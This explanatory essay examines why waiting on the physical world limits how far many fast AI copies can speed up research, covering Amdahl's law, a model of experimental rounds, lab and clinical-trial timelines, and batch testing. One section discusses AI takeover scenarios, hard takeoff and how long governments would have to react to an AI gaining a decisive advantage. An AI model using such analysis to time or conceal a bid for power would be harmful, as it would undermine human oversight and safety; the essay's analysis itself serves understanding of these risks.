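# How waiting on the physical world limits what many fast AI copies can speed up

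## Why some work cannot be hurried by adding workers

How long a project takes depends partly on how much labour it needs and partly on how long people must wait for results. More workers, or faster ones, finish the labour sooner, but they can't shorten the two days a bacterial colony needs to grow or the six weeks a licensing office takes to answer. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers can run many AI systems at once, and future systems may think much faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for much of the information they need from the physical world.

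A laboratory studying how a line of human cells responds to a change in one gene might have to wait three weeks for the cells to grow before it can measure anything. If a million copies of an AI model (separate instances running at the same time) took over the project, and each thought 100 times faster than a person, each would do almost six years' worth of thinking during the wait, and together they would do almost six million years' worth, but the cells would still take three weeks to grow. The number of copies and their speed are in line with *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of instances working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He acknowledges that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, and he sees no obvious way to speed this up.

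The three weeks are *wall-clock time*, which is time as it passes in the world, not hours of labour or computation. A *round* is one cycle of choosing a test or action, carrying it out, and reading the result before choosing the next. A round's *latency* is the wall-clock time its physical part takes, here three weeks. If the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last, the rounds must happen one after another. The number of rounds that must happen in sequence is the project's *serial depth*.

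*Throughput*, by contrast, is the number of tests or products completed per unit of time, however long each one takes. A laboratory with a hundred incubators has a hundred times the throughput of a laboratory with one, but the same latency. A lot of confused argument about fast AI comes from mixing up the two.

Last, *non-compressible time* is the part of a project's duration that no added labour, intelligence or money can shorten with a given method. The three weeks it takes to grow those cells in that way are non-compressible, but someone who finds a different measurement may not have to wait that long.

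### Waiting for a thought and waiting for a result

Even with nothing physical to wait for, one step in a line of reasoning can depend on the result of another. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the limits and consequences of ever faster computing, gives the example of adding N numbers. One processor needs about N steps. N processors can add the numbers in pairs simultaneously, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains, which takes about log N steps. For 1,024 numbers, that means ten steps instead of 1,023. Adding more processors cannot reduce the number below ten, because each round of sums needs the results of the previous round. The longest chain of dependent steps is called the *critical path*, and in some problems it includes nearly all the work. For example, to calculate where three bodies pulling on one another by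 gravity will be next year, a program has to work out where they will be tomorrow, then the day after, and so on.

A faster processor shortens a chain of that sort. If each addition takes half as long, so do the ten steps. But a faster processor does not make a cell culture grow faster. Faster thinking can therefore speed up a sequence of reasoning steps, though extra copies cannot, and neither can speed up a sequence in which each step has to wait on a physical process.

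Finding the faults in a program, Sandberg notes, requires watching it for a time proportional to the average time between failures. A fast program shows its internal faults quickly, and more testers also help. But a program that deals with people or the outside environment may fail only rarely, in unusual situations, and then waiting for those situations limits how quickly the faults can be found, however fast the machine is.

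### Amdahl's law

The usual formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster comes from computer design. In the 1960s some designers expected the next big gains to come from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against this using statistics on computer use. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were housekeeping (managing data, as opposed to solving the problem). That share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone would cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping alone would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

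The paper contains no equations. Later writers supplied one, and in the notation of Saylor Academy, which publishes free course material, it comes to this:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, is unchanged. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − p). If 95% of a twenty-hour program can run in parallel, the other hour remains, so no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster.

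*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more everyday example. A shopping trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes. In the formula, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S is 2.5. An infinitely fast car would raise S only to 3.

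The standard criticism of Amdahl's law is that it assumes the size of the job is fixed. In a comment printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observes that on larger problems the sequential share can become negligible, and very large numbers of processors then work efficiently. The laboratory equivalent would be to have the million copies run ten thousand cell experiments instead of one. This would increase throughput, which is what matters for some purposes, but anyone who needs the answer at the end of one particular chain of experiments would wait as long as before.

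### A model of rounds

The fraction p does not show where the waiting comes from. A slightly more detailed model does:

T = R × (L + D/s)

T is the project's total wall-clock time. R is the number of rounds that must run in sequence (the serial depth), L is the latency of each round, D is the time a human team would spend thinking in each round, and s is how many times faster than that team the AI thinks. D covers reading the last result, working out what it means, and planning the next test. If R and L stay fixed, the model reduces to Amdahl's law with p = D/(L + D).

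Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with three weeks of waiting and three weeks of thinking. At human speed it takes 60 weeks. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the three weeks of thinking in each round shrink to about five hours, but the project still takes 30.3 weeks, about half the original time. Going from 100 times to 10,000 times faster saves only about two more days over the whole project. The table also shows what happens when the rounds themselves change.

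| | Rounds | Waiting per round (weeks) | Thinking per round (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 10 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 10 | 3 | 0.03 | 30.3 | 2.0 |
| Thinking 10,000 times faster | 10 | 3 | 0.0003 | 30.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times faster, shorter rounds | 10 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 times faster, fewer rounds | 4 | 3 | 0.03 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
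| 100 times faster, fewer and shorter rounds | 4 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 6.1 | 9.8 |

A project can be sped up by running fewer rounds, shortening each round, or reducing the time between rounds. Faster thinking directly reduces only the time between rounds, and at 100 times human speed it has already removed nearly all of that time. Further progress has to come from fewer or shorter rounds, which also save a larger share of the total when thinking is fast. At human pace, cutting the wait in each round from 3 weeks to 1.5 shortens the project by a quarter, from 60 weeks to 45. With thinking 100 times faster, the same cut almost halves the total.

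The number of copies does not appear in the formula, so a million copies change T only if they lower R or L, for example by designing an experiment that settles several questions at once or building a quicker instrument. Splitting up the thinking in D would help little, because D/s is already only five hours. Fast thinkers can put a lot of thought into lowering R and L without much delay. Suppose that cutting R from ten rounds to four and L from 3 weeks to 1.5 took ten times as much thinking per round, or 30 weeks of human thought instead of 3. At 100 times human speed, that thinking takes 0.3 weeks per round, and the project still finishes in 7.2 weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their view on this optimistic case, since they hold that good enough reasoning makes many tests unnecessary.

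The model is crude because it ignores that rounds differ in length, that some experiments fail for mundane reasons and have to be repeated, and that thinking can overlap with waiting. It also treats R as known, though in most research nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a problem will take. The formula still gives a minimum project time of R × L for a given method, however clever or numerous the workers are.

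### Where the question came from

Fred Brooks, who had run the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote about late software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He criticized the man-month as a unit because it can lead managers to treat twelve people working for one month as equivalent to one person working for twelve. The two cost the same, but they produce the same progress only if the task can be split among workers who never need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. When the steps of a task must happen in sequence, adding workers doesn't shorten it. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months regardless of how many women take part.

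Tasks that people can divide but have to coordinate fall in between. Newcomers need training, and if each of n parts of the work has to be coordinated with every other part, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job and reach the first of four milestones a month late. If the rest of the estimate holds, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, after which five people have one month to do more than seven person-months of work. The project finishes as late as it would have without the new people. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law, though he himself called it an outrageous oversimplification.

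AI copies escape some of this. A new copy starts with everything in the shared weights and needs to learn only the details of the project, so the month of training may shrink to very little. The need for coordination does not obviously go away, since a million copies make about 500 billion pairs, although no sensible organisation would connect them all. The remark that carries over most directly comes near the end of Brooks's chapter, where he says that the number of months a project takes depends on its sequential constraints, and the number of people who can usefully work on it depends on the number of independent subtasks. He counted both debugging and pregnancy as sequential constraints, and there was little reason to separate them when programmers were human. A mind that thinks 100 times faster would do much of the debugging 100 times faster, but a pregnancy would still take nine months.

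Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain in software, running 10,000 times faster than the original (the passage is reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes at that speed, so the fall would still seem slow.) The argument that hardware could support such speeds is that the components of a digital mind would be ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a three-week cell culture would take about 575 years of subjective time.

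The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly argues against the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world within days of its arrival. He quotes a scenario in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in hours, solves the design of artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to commercial laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly attributes this kind of thinking to a "confusion between intelligence and work". He argues that nobody will find out how cells age by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because much of the data needed does not exist yet, and experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time. In his view,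 simulations don't remove the delay, since people have to check them against the real thing at the speed of the real thing. In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds experience and creativity to the things besides intelligence that solve problems.

The scenario that Kelly attacks already includes a two-day wait. In the round model its R is 1, because the proteins work the first time. Kelly thinks R is large, and he expects that ending death by old age would take many generations of experiments. His objection seems well aimed, since getting an unfamiliar physical device right at the first attempt is a very strong assumption. But his further conclusion that readers can relax doesn't follow. He says that most experiments on living things take years, months or at least days, and he expects no instant discoveries even in the first year after such an AI appears. But he never estimates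 how many rounds any project would need, and his range for a single experiment is very wide. Ten rounds would take a month at three days each, or twenty years at two years each. He also concedes that discovery may speed up significantly.

Later writers mostly accept that the wait exists but disagree about its length. Amodei expects neither instant transformation nor very little benefit from extra intelligence. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a research programme short of data or waiting on experiments may gain little from more thought. He describes experiments as having a latency and an irreducible number of iterations, which match L and R almost exactly. His forecast that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years depends on neither being very large. He also expects intelligence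 to find ways around some limits over time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals. In the model, such a change of method sets a new floor.

### How long rivals have to react

Much of the interest in this floor comes from a worry that an AI could gain power quickly. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, by Kaj Sotala, describes a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI gains advantages and influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can react properly. Whether that can happen depends partly on how many physical trials the AI's plan needs. If the plan requires a new weapon or manufacturing process that needs ten rounds of trials lasting three weeks each, rivals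 and governments have at least 30 weeks to react between the start of the first round and the end of the last.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it, by how long they take. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Sandberg says that a slow takeoff leaves ample time for considered responses, while in a fast one events move faster than people can make decisions. In a moderate takeoff, people may not have time to deliberate much, but they can carry out plans they made beforehand. Both the 30-week and 6-week projects in the worked example fall in this middle range, and the difference between them could decide whether a government has time to draft a response or only to use one it has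 already prepared.

Waiting also shrinks the leader's advantage over its rivals. Suppose the leader's AI thinks 100 times faster than people and a rival's only 10 times faster, and both start the ten-round project on the same day with the same method. The leader finishes in 30.3 weeks and the rival in 33, so thinking ten times faster saves the leader less than three weeks. If the project took the same amount of thinking but no waiting, they would finish in 0.3 weeks and 3 weeks. But if the leader alone discovers how to do the work in four rounds of 1.5 weeks, it finishes in 6.1 weeks, almost 27 weeks before the rival. For work that depends on physical trials, a large lead is therefore much more likely to come from a better method than from faster thinking, and a method can leak or be copied.

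Rivals may not use the time these delays give them. They first have to notice the work, and a tray of cells in a private laboratory is hard to spot. Their response may also need physical trials, with their own rounds and delays. If a defence takes 30 weeks to develop and the plan it is meant to stop takes six, someone has to start on the defence about half a year before the plan begins.

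## Laboratory and clinical experiments

The three weeks of cell growth in the worked examples was an assumption. In a real laboratory, a round contains several waits with different causes, and much of the waiting has little to do with biology.

### One round at the bench

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a modified gene does. She orders the DNA from a company that builds it to a given sequence. When it arrives, she makes more of it, inserts it into a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own), and gets bacteria, usually *E. coli*, to take the plasmid up. The bacteria multiply on a plate until they form visible colonies, and she grows one colony in liquid to get enough plasmid to extract. Then she checks the sequence, puts the plasmid into the cells she wants to study, and measures what happens.

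Cloning, which means inserting a new piece of DNA into cells and growing copies of it, can take up to a week, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay. *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, published by Asimov Press, puts the minimum at three days if nothing goes wrong. Often the cells don't take up the DNA, or the sequence picks up a mutation, and cloning takes weeks instead.

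Outside companies now do some of the later steps, and their speed varies a lot. *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (Malina) describes one that returns plasmid sequences overnight and another that guarantees results within three weeks for tests of whether designed proteins bind to their targets. Malina considers both unusually good service, since just getting a price quote from a contract laboratory can take days. Research on people also needs ethics approval. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites average approval times of 50 to 138 days.

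| Step | Rough time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of ordered DNA | Several days to a few weeks | Manufacture, queues, shipping |
| Copying, pasting and inserting it | Several hours to a day per step | Short reactions, staff |
| Growing *E. coli* colonies | At least 14 hours | Growth |
| Growing one colony in liquid | 24 hours | Growth |
| Checking the sequence | Overnight | Shipping, machine time |
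| Testing a protein at an outside company | Up to three weeks | Shipping, queues, the test itself |
| Ethics approval, where needed | 50 to 138 days on average | Committees |

Only about 38 hours of this is spent waiting for bacteria to grow. A protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe gives some idea of how much the other waits matter. The project took six months in an automated laboratory, including shipping delays, compared with the 6 to 12 months it would have taken with ordinary methods. The researchers who ran it thought better planning could cut the six months to two, and continuous operation could cut them to one or two weeks, which would mean that less than a tenth of the time was unavoidable. The estimate of one or two weeks may well be optimistic, but even finishing in two months would save two thirds of the time without making anything grow faster.

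Work on human cells has a much longer minimum time than work on bacteria, because human cells divide more slowly. Asimov Press reports that *E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes under the best conditions, and that the fastest known bacterium, *Clostridium perfringens*, doubles about every six. HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells that laboratories favour partly for their speed, take 17 hours. Ordinary human cells that divide quickly take about 23 hours, and spend eight of those copying their DNA. A thousandfold increase needs ten doublings, which take *E. coli* a little over three hours, HeLa cells a week, and the ordinary human cells nearly ten days. Cells taken fresh from living tissue can need weeks to cover a flask, and after a few doublings they slow down or stop.

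### Mice and patients

Malina considers it nearly impossible to complete an experimental cycle with mice in less than two to four weeks for under a thousand dollars. An experiment on the offspring of a particular cross takes longer, because a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the young need roughly another six to eight weeks to mature. A study of ageing may have to run for most of a mouse's two- to three-year life.

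Drugs that look promising in animals go on to trials in people, usually in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through phase 3.

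At the slow end, the FDA's ranges add up to a little under seven years, but the actual average is longer. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts it at 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years, for 2014 to 2018, up from 83.1 months for 2008 to 2013. Either the FDA's ranges are optimistic or drugs spend a long time between trials, and probably both. FDA review is a small part of the total, having fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. A drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from first research to approval.

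Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) fairly describes the OpenAI paper as a policy pitch, though the paper's trial figures come from earlier published work. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports a steeper rise in trial length, more than a third over the past decade, perhaps because it counts different trials or years. Neither source shows trials getting shorter.

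### A three-year project in 3.6 months

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how far AI could shorten a whole biomedical project. They searched work from the five years up to March 2025 for reports of AI or automation speeding up research tasks, and found 20 acceleration factors (how many times faster a task gets) in 16 publications. The values fell into two groups. Many were below 3, such as 1.7 for a robot that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. The rest were above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for thinking tasks. At the top end, an AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours.

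From this they set up two scenarios. In the near one, AI makes both thinking and physical work twice as fast. In the far one, thinking becomes 100 times faster and physical work 25 times. Their formula is

total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

which is Amdahl's law with the unimproved share written as months of biological waiting. They applied it to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of thinking and 12 of physical work. Three of those 12 months are time that the organisms need whatever anyone does. The table gives the length of the project in months for each combination.

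| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the far scenario, the thinking takes about a week and the compressible physical work about 11 days. Biological waiting takes the other three months, and its share of the project's duration rises from 8% to 83%. The project runs ten times faster, and even infinitely fast workers could not make it more than 12 times faster.

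The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumed three months of biological waiting. With six months of waiting, the same factors give a project of 6.5 months and a speed-up of 5.6 times. With one month, they give a project of 1.7 months and a speed-up of 21 times. The example shows how the bottleneck moves as everything else gets faster, but it can't show how large the speed-up would be for biomedicine in general.

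The 3.6 months may be too low even for this project, partly because some of the physical factors measure throughput rather than duration. The review includes a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days. An experiment takes half a day by hand, so the robot was about 40 times faster. But it handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock, so the gain would be much smaller for a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Although Hebenstreit and colleagues make the same point about such robots, their formula applies the factor directly to duration.

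They also class ethics approval and publication as thinking tasks, and so assume that both go 100 times faster. A 50-day approval would then take half a day. That could happen if institutions let software make the decision, but if a committee still meets on its usual schedule, the approval alone adds between 1.6 and 4.5 months, and the project takes five to eight months instead of 3.6. Peer review is also mostly waiting. It took 17 weeks in one study they cite, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review.

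They also asked eight researchers about a study each had led or coordinated that appeared in a leading journal. The projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on thinking tasks. All seven who answered on experiment design thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. The researchers found the factors for paperwork more plausible, and four of seven accepted the one for ethics approval. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that measuring an effect three months after treatment takes three months.

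Eight people is a very small sample, and all eight had published successful projects. They also saw the published acceleration figures before giving their opinions, which may have raised their answers. Their near-unanimity on experiments is still some evidence, since they know what took the time in their own projects. But they were judging whether a figure was too high, so their answers don't show whether they would have accepted a figure of 20 or 2. All eight rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit. The paper's abstract calls this a critical bottleneck, although two of the eight chose only "moderate".

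### Shortening the round

The three months are fixed only for a given method, and Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately excluded changes of method. One fairly ordinary change is to replace *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and forms colonies in six hours instead of 14. In a laboratory staffed by people, working hours limit the benefit. If a researcher spreads the bacteria on a plate at six in the evening, *E. coli* colonies are ready at eight the next morning and *Vibrio* colonies at midnight, when nobody is there to pick them. She saves time only if she starts in the morning or has a robot that works at night.

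Efforts to speed up slower bacteria have had little success. Asimov Press describes a slow strain of *E. coli* that normally takes an hour to double. Researchers in South Korea gave it two extra places to start copying its DNA, which cut the doubling time by four minutes. Removing genes does not necessarily speed up division, even though it leaves less DNA to copy. The newest version of one stripped-down bacterium takes twice as long to divide as its predecessors.

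A cell-free system avoids the wait for cells to grow. It is an extract of broken-up cells that still contains the machinery for making proteins, so a researcher can add DNA and have protein within hours. McCarty estimates that cloning without organisms, or with *E. coli* that grew twice as fast, would save a day or two. A cell-free test can't show how the protein behaves inside a living cell, so for many questions researchers still have to test in cells later.

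Getting DNA sooner may save more time than growing bacteria faster. Suppose the DNA takes ten days to arrive, cloning takes three and the measurement takes four, for a round of 17 days. Bacteria that grew twice as fast would save about 19 hours. Making the DNA in the same building in one day would cut the round to eight days. The price of DNA also matters, mainly because it affects how many experiments a lab can run. McCarty puts the price of synthetic DNA at about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 and $0.10 today, with no further fall since 2020.

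In clinical trials, a lot of the time goes on finding enough patients, and the number needed depends on how well the drug works. A common rule of thumb is

n = 16 / d²

where n is the number of patients in each of two groups and d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary anyway. This many patients gives about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A drug with a small effect, d = 0.2, needs 400 patients per group. Twice the effect needs only a quarter as many. If hospitals recruit 20 patients a month and follow each for a year, the weaker drug's trial takes 52 months and the stronger one's 22. Doubling the effect again brings it to 14.5 months, and after that there is little left to save, because the year of follow-up doesn't shrink.

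Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to how little most therapies help. He says the average cancer drug adds only a few months of survival, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it works at all. He contrasts such drugs with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which reached approval in nine months, though their developers also overlapped the trial stages. An extreme case is the gene-editing therapy that a team made for a single infant in early 2025. It took six months, according to OpenAI, with no trial of hundreds of patients. However, one child's recovery is weak evidence of how the next child will respond.

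Shortening a trial's follow-up usually means using a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the slower outcome of interest. This worked for HIV drugs. Trials originally had to count AIDS-related illnesses and deaths, which can take years to appear. The amount of virus in the blood falls within weeks of starting an effective drug, and trials during the 1990s showed that patients whose levels fell also stayed healthier and lived longer. The FDA then began approving HIV drugs based on virus levels measured over 24 to 48 weeks.

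The best-known failure of a surrogate measure is in heart medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts often produce extra beats, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this reduced deaths, and included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Results published in 1991 showed that two drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

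Both cases needed a slow trial to find out whether the surrogate could be trusted. A surrogate therefore saves time mainly on later drugs of a similar kind. The earlier evidence may not apply to a drug that works in a new way, which is a problem for forecasts that expect AI to produce many new kinds of drug. Ageing is probably the hardest case, because the outcome takes decades and nobody has yet shown that an early measurement can replace it.

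### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, which he admits may sound absurd, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. This fits his view that experiments take a minimum amount of time and must be repeated a minimum number of times, since any number of projects can run in parallel but each must still complete its own rounds of experiments.

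The forecast therefore depends on how long the chains of dependent discoveries are. Amodei thinks they are mostly short. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that many or most of these discoveries are independent of each other. He thinks more talent could make them ten times as frequent, because a few people make a disproportionate share of them and many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that had been known since the 1980s but took another 25 years to become a gene-editing tool.

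The example is weaker than it looks. Biologists in the 1980s had found odd repeated sequences and did not know what they were for. No experiment showed bacteria using them against viruses until 2007, and researchers needed further experiments to work out how the parts functioned. Some of the 25 years passed because of a shortage of ideas or interest, which more intelligence could have fixed, but some went to running successive experiments.

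The round model gives a fairly clear test for medicine. If a trial programme takes seven and a half years and the full path to approval takes 12 to 15, removing everything except the trials speeds up a drug by a factor of 1.6 to 2, far short of ten. Three attempts in sequence, each learning from the last, would take more than 22 years. Amodei expects about a year per drug from start to finish and "a few tries", so three attempts would take three years, which fits easily into five to ten years. Fitting them into a single year would leave four months for each, less than half the time the COVID-19 vaccines took. His upper and lower limits are consistent with each other, but his forecast depends almost entirely on trials shrinking from seven and a half years to one.

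That seems plausible for drugs with large effects that show up quickly. It seems much less plausible for slow diseases, and he partly concedes this when he notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing they had.

McCarty has doubts about the speed because he thinks many of the bottlenecks at the laboratory bench are physical and that biologists lack the data an AI would need. If someone moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, for example, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. R therefore stays high in the round model, because reasoning can't replace the test. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because of a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket. An AI without eyes and hands in the room might have taken longer. Amodei would answer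 that he has in mind an AI that runs experiments and invents new methods, not one that only analyses existing data, and the two of them agree on most of the bottlenecks. A stronger doubt is that data and social obstacles limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little. Amodei says Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised this view but don't fully hold it.

Other people find the forecast too slow. They object that it has many AIs somewhat smarter than the best humans staying at that level for a decade, when such AIs would presumably build better ones. A field that received more thought in a year than in its whole history might find ways around most of its delays, including by building far better robots and instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think good reasoning makes many tests unnecessary, are close to this position. Amodei does expect AIs to improve themselves,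 but he thinks the effect on science will be modest because other factors will limit progress by then.

People disagree about how far R and L fall as intelligence rises, and neither side has much evidence beyond the human range. Those who expect faster progress are right that a few changes of method could lower both a lot, and nobody can rule out methods that haven't been thought of yet. But by Amdahl's law, their view holds only if such reductions happen in nearly every step of a project.

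### AI-designed drugs in trials

So far AI has saved time mostly before trials begin. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says this would normally take three to four years, while Hebenstreit and colleagues use a baseline of at least five to six years. The speed-up is therefore a little over twofold or nearly fourfold, depending on the baseline. The drug then had to go through trials like any other. A phase 2a trial, published in June 2025, found that patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses. The trial had only 71 patients, and Singh calls for confirmation in larger groups.

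As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its makers used physics-based simulation along with machine learning. China has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that it took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials. That is fast, but the figure comes from the university that developed the drug, through Chinese state media. The AI's best-documented contribution was to narrow more than 100 candidate molecules to nine in days. It also helped that mild COVID-19 lasts only days or weeks, so researchers could see quickly whether the drug had worked.

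Better-chosen drugs could also save time by failing less often, since a phase 2 failure can set developers back several years. The evidence conflicts. Axios reports that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as others. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a 45% success rate in phase 2 for companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry, but cautions that the data are limited. With so few drugs, a handful of results could create or erase the gap. Today 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval, by OpenAI's figures. If the higher success rate held and nothing else changed, that would rise to about 12%. Developers would then need roughly eight candidates for each approved drug instead of 13, but each approved drug would still spend as long in trials.

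## Running many experiments at once

Faster-growing bacteria or an earlier measurement can shorten each round of a project. Running many tests at the same time can reduce the number of rounds, because a researcher can sometimes run a second test alongside the first instead of waiting for the first result. A *batch* is a set of tests that she chooses before seeing any of their results. In an *adaptive design*, she chooses later tests based on earlier results. How much time batches save depends mostly on how much the later tests need the earlier results, which varies enormously.

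### A contaminated sample and a branching path

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated, and a test on a mixture of samples comes back positive if the contaminated one is in it. The obvious method is to mix a drop from each of 500 samples, test the mixture to see which half contains the contaminated sample, and then split that half again. Ten tests are enough, since ten halvings can single out one item among 1,024. But each test has to wait for the result of the one before, so the search takes ten rounds.

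She can also do it with ten tests in a single round. She numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, using ten ones and zeros. The first mixture contains a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the contaminated sample is number 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, then mixtures 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 come back positive and the rest negative. She reads each positive as a 1 and each negative as a 0 to get the sample's number. If a test takes a day, she has the answer in one day instead of ten, with the same number of tests.

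This works because the researcher can find the seventh digit without knowing the other nine. It also requires that only one sample be contaminated. If samples 1 and 2 were both contaminated, the results would be the same as if only sample 3 were.

A second round fixes this with fairly few extra tests. On the first day she also tests the ten opposite mixtures, made from the samples with a 0 in each place, for 20 tests in all. Wherever the two contaminated samples differ in a digit, both mixtures for that digit come back positive. She picks one of those digits and looks only at samples with a 1 there, which include just one of the contaminated samples. At most nine more tests, all on the second day, find that sample's remaining digits, and the other sample's digits follow. That makes at most 29 tests in two rounds. Repeated halving, done once for each contaminated sample, would take about 20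 tests in 20 rounds. Testing mixtures in this way is called *group testing*.

Suppose a chemist has a ten-step problem in which each result shows which of two experiments to do next. If she runs them one at a time, she needs ten experiments and ten rounds. To finish in one round, she would have to run every experiment she might need, which means one for the first step, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That comes to 1,023 experiments, and she would use the results of only ten.

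She can also compromise by running 2^m − 1 tests per round. Each round then covers m steps, so the number of rounds falls only by a factor of m.

| Steps covered per round (m) | Tests per round | Rounds for ten steps | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Small batches are efficient here, since running three tests per round halves the time and adds only five tests. Large batches are less efficient. On a longer path, going from about a thousand tests per round to about a million lets the chemist cover 20 steps per round instead of 10, so she needs a thousand times as much laboratory space to work twice as fast. If each result could point to any of ten next experiments instead of two, a million tests per round would cover just six steps.

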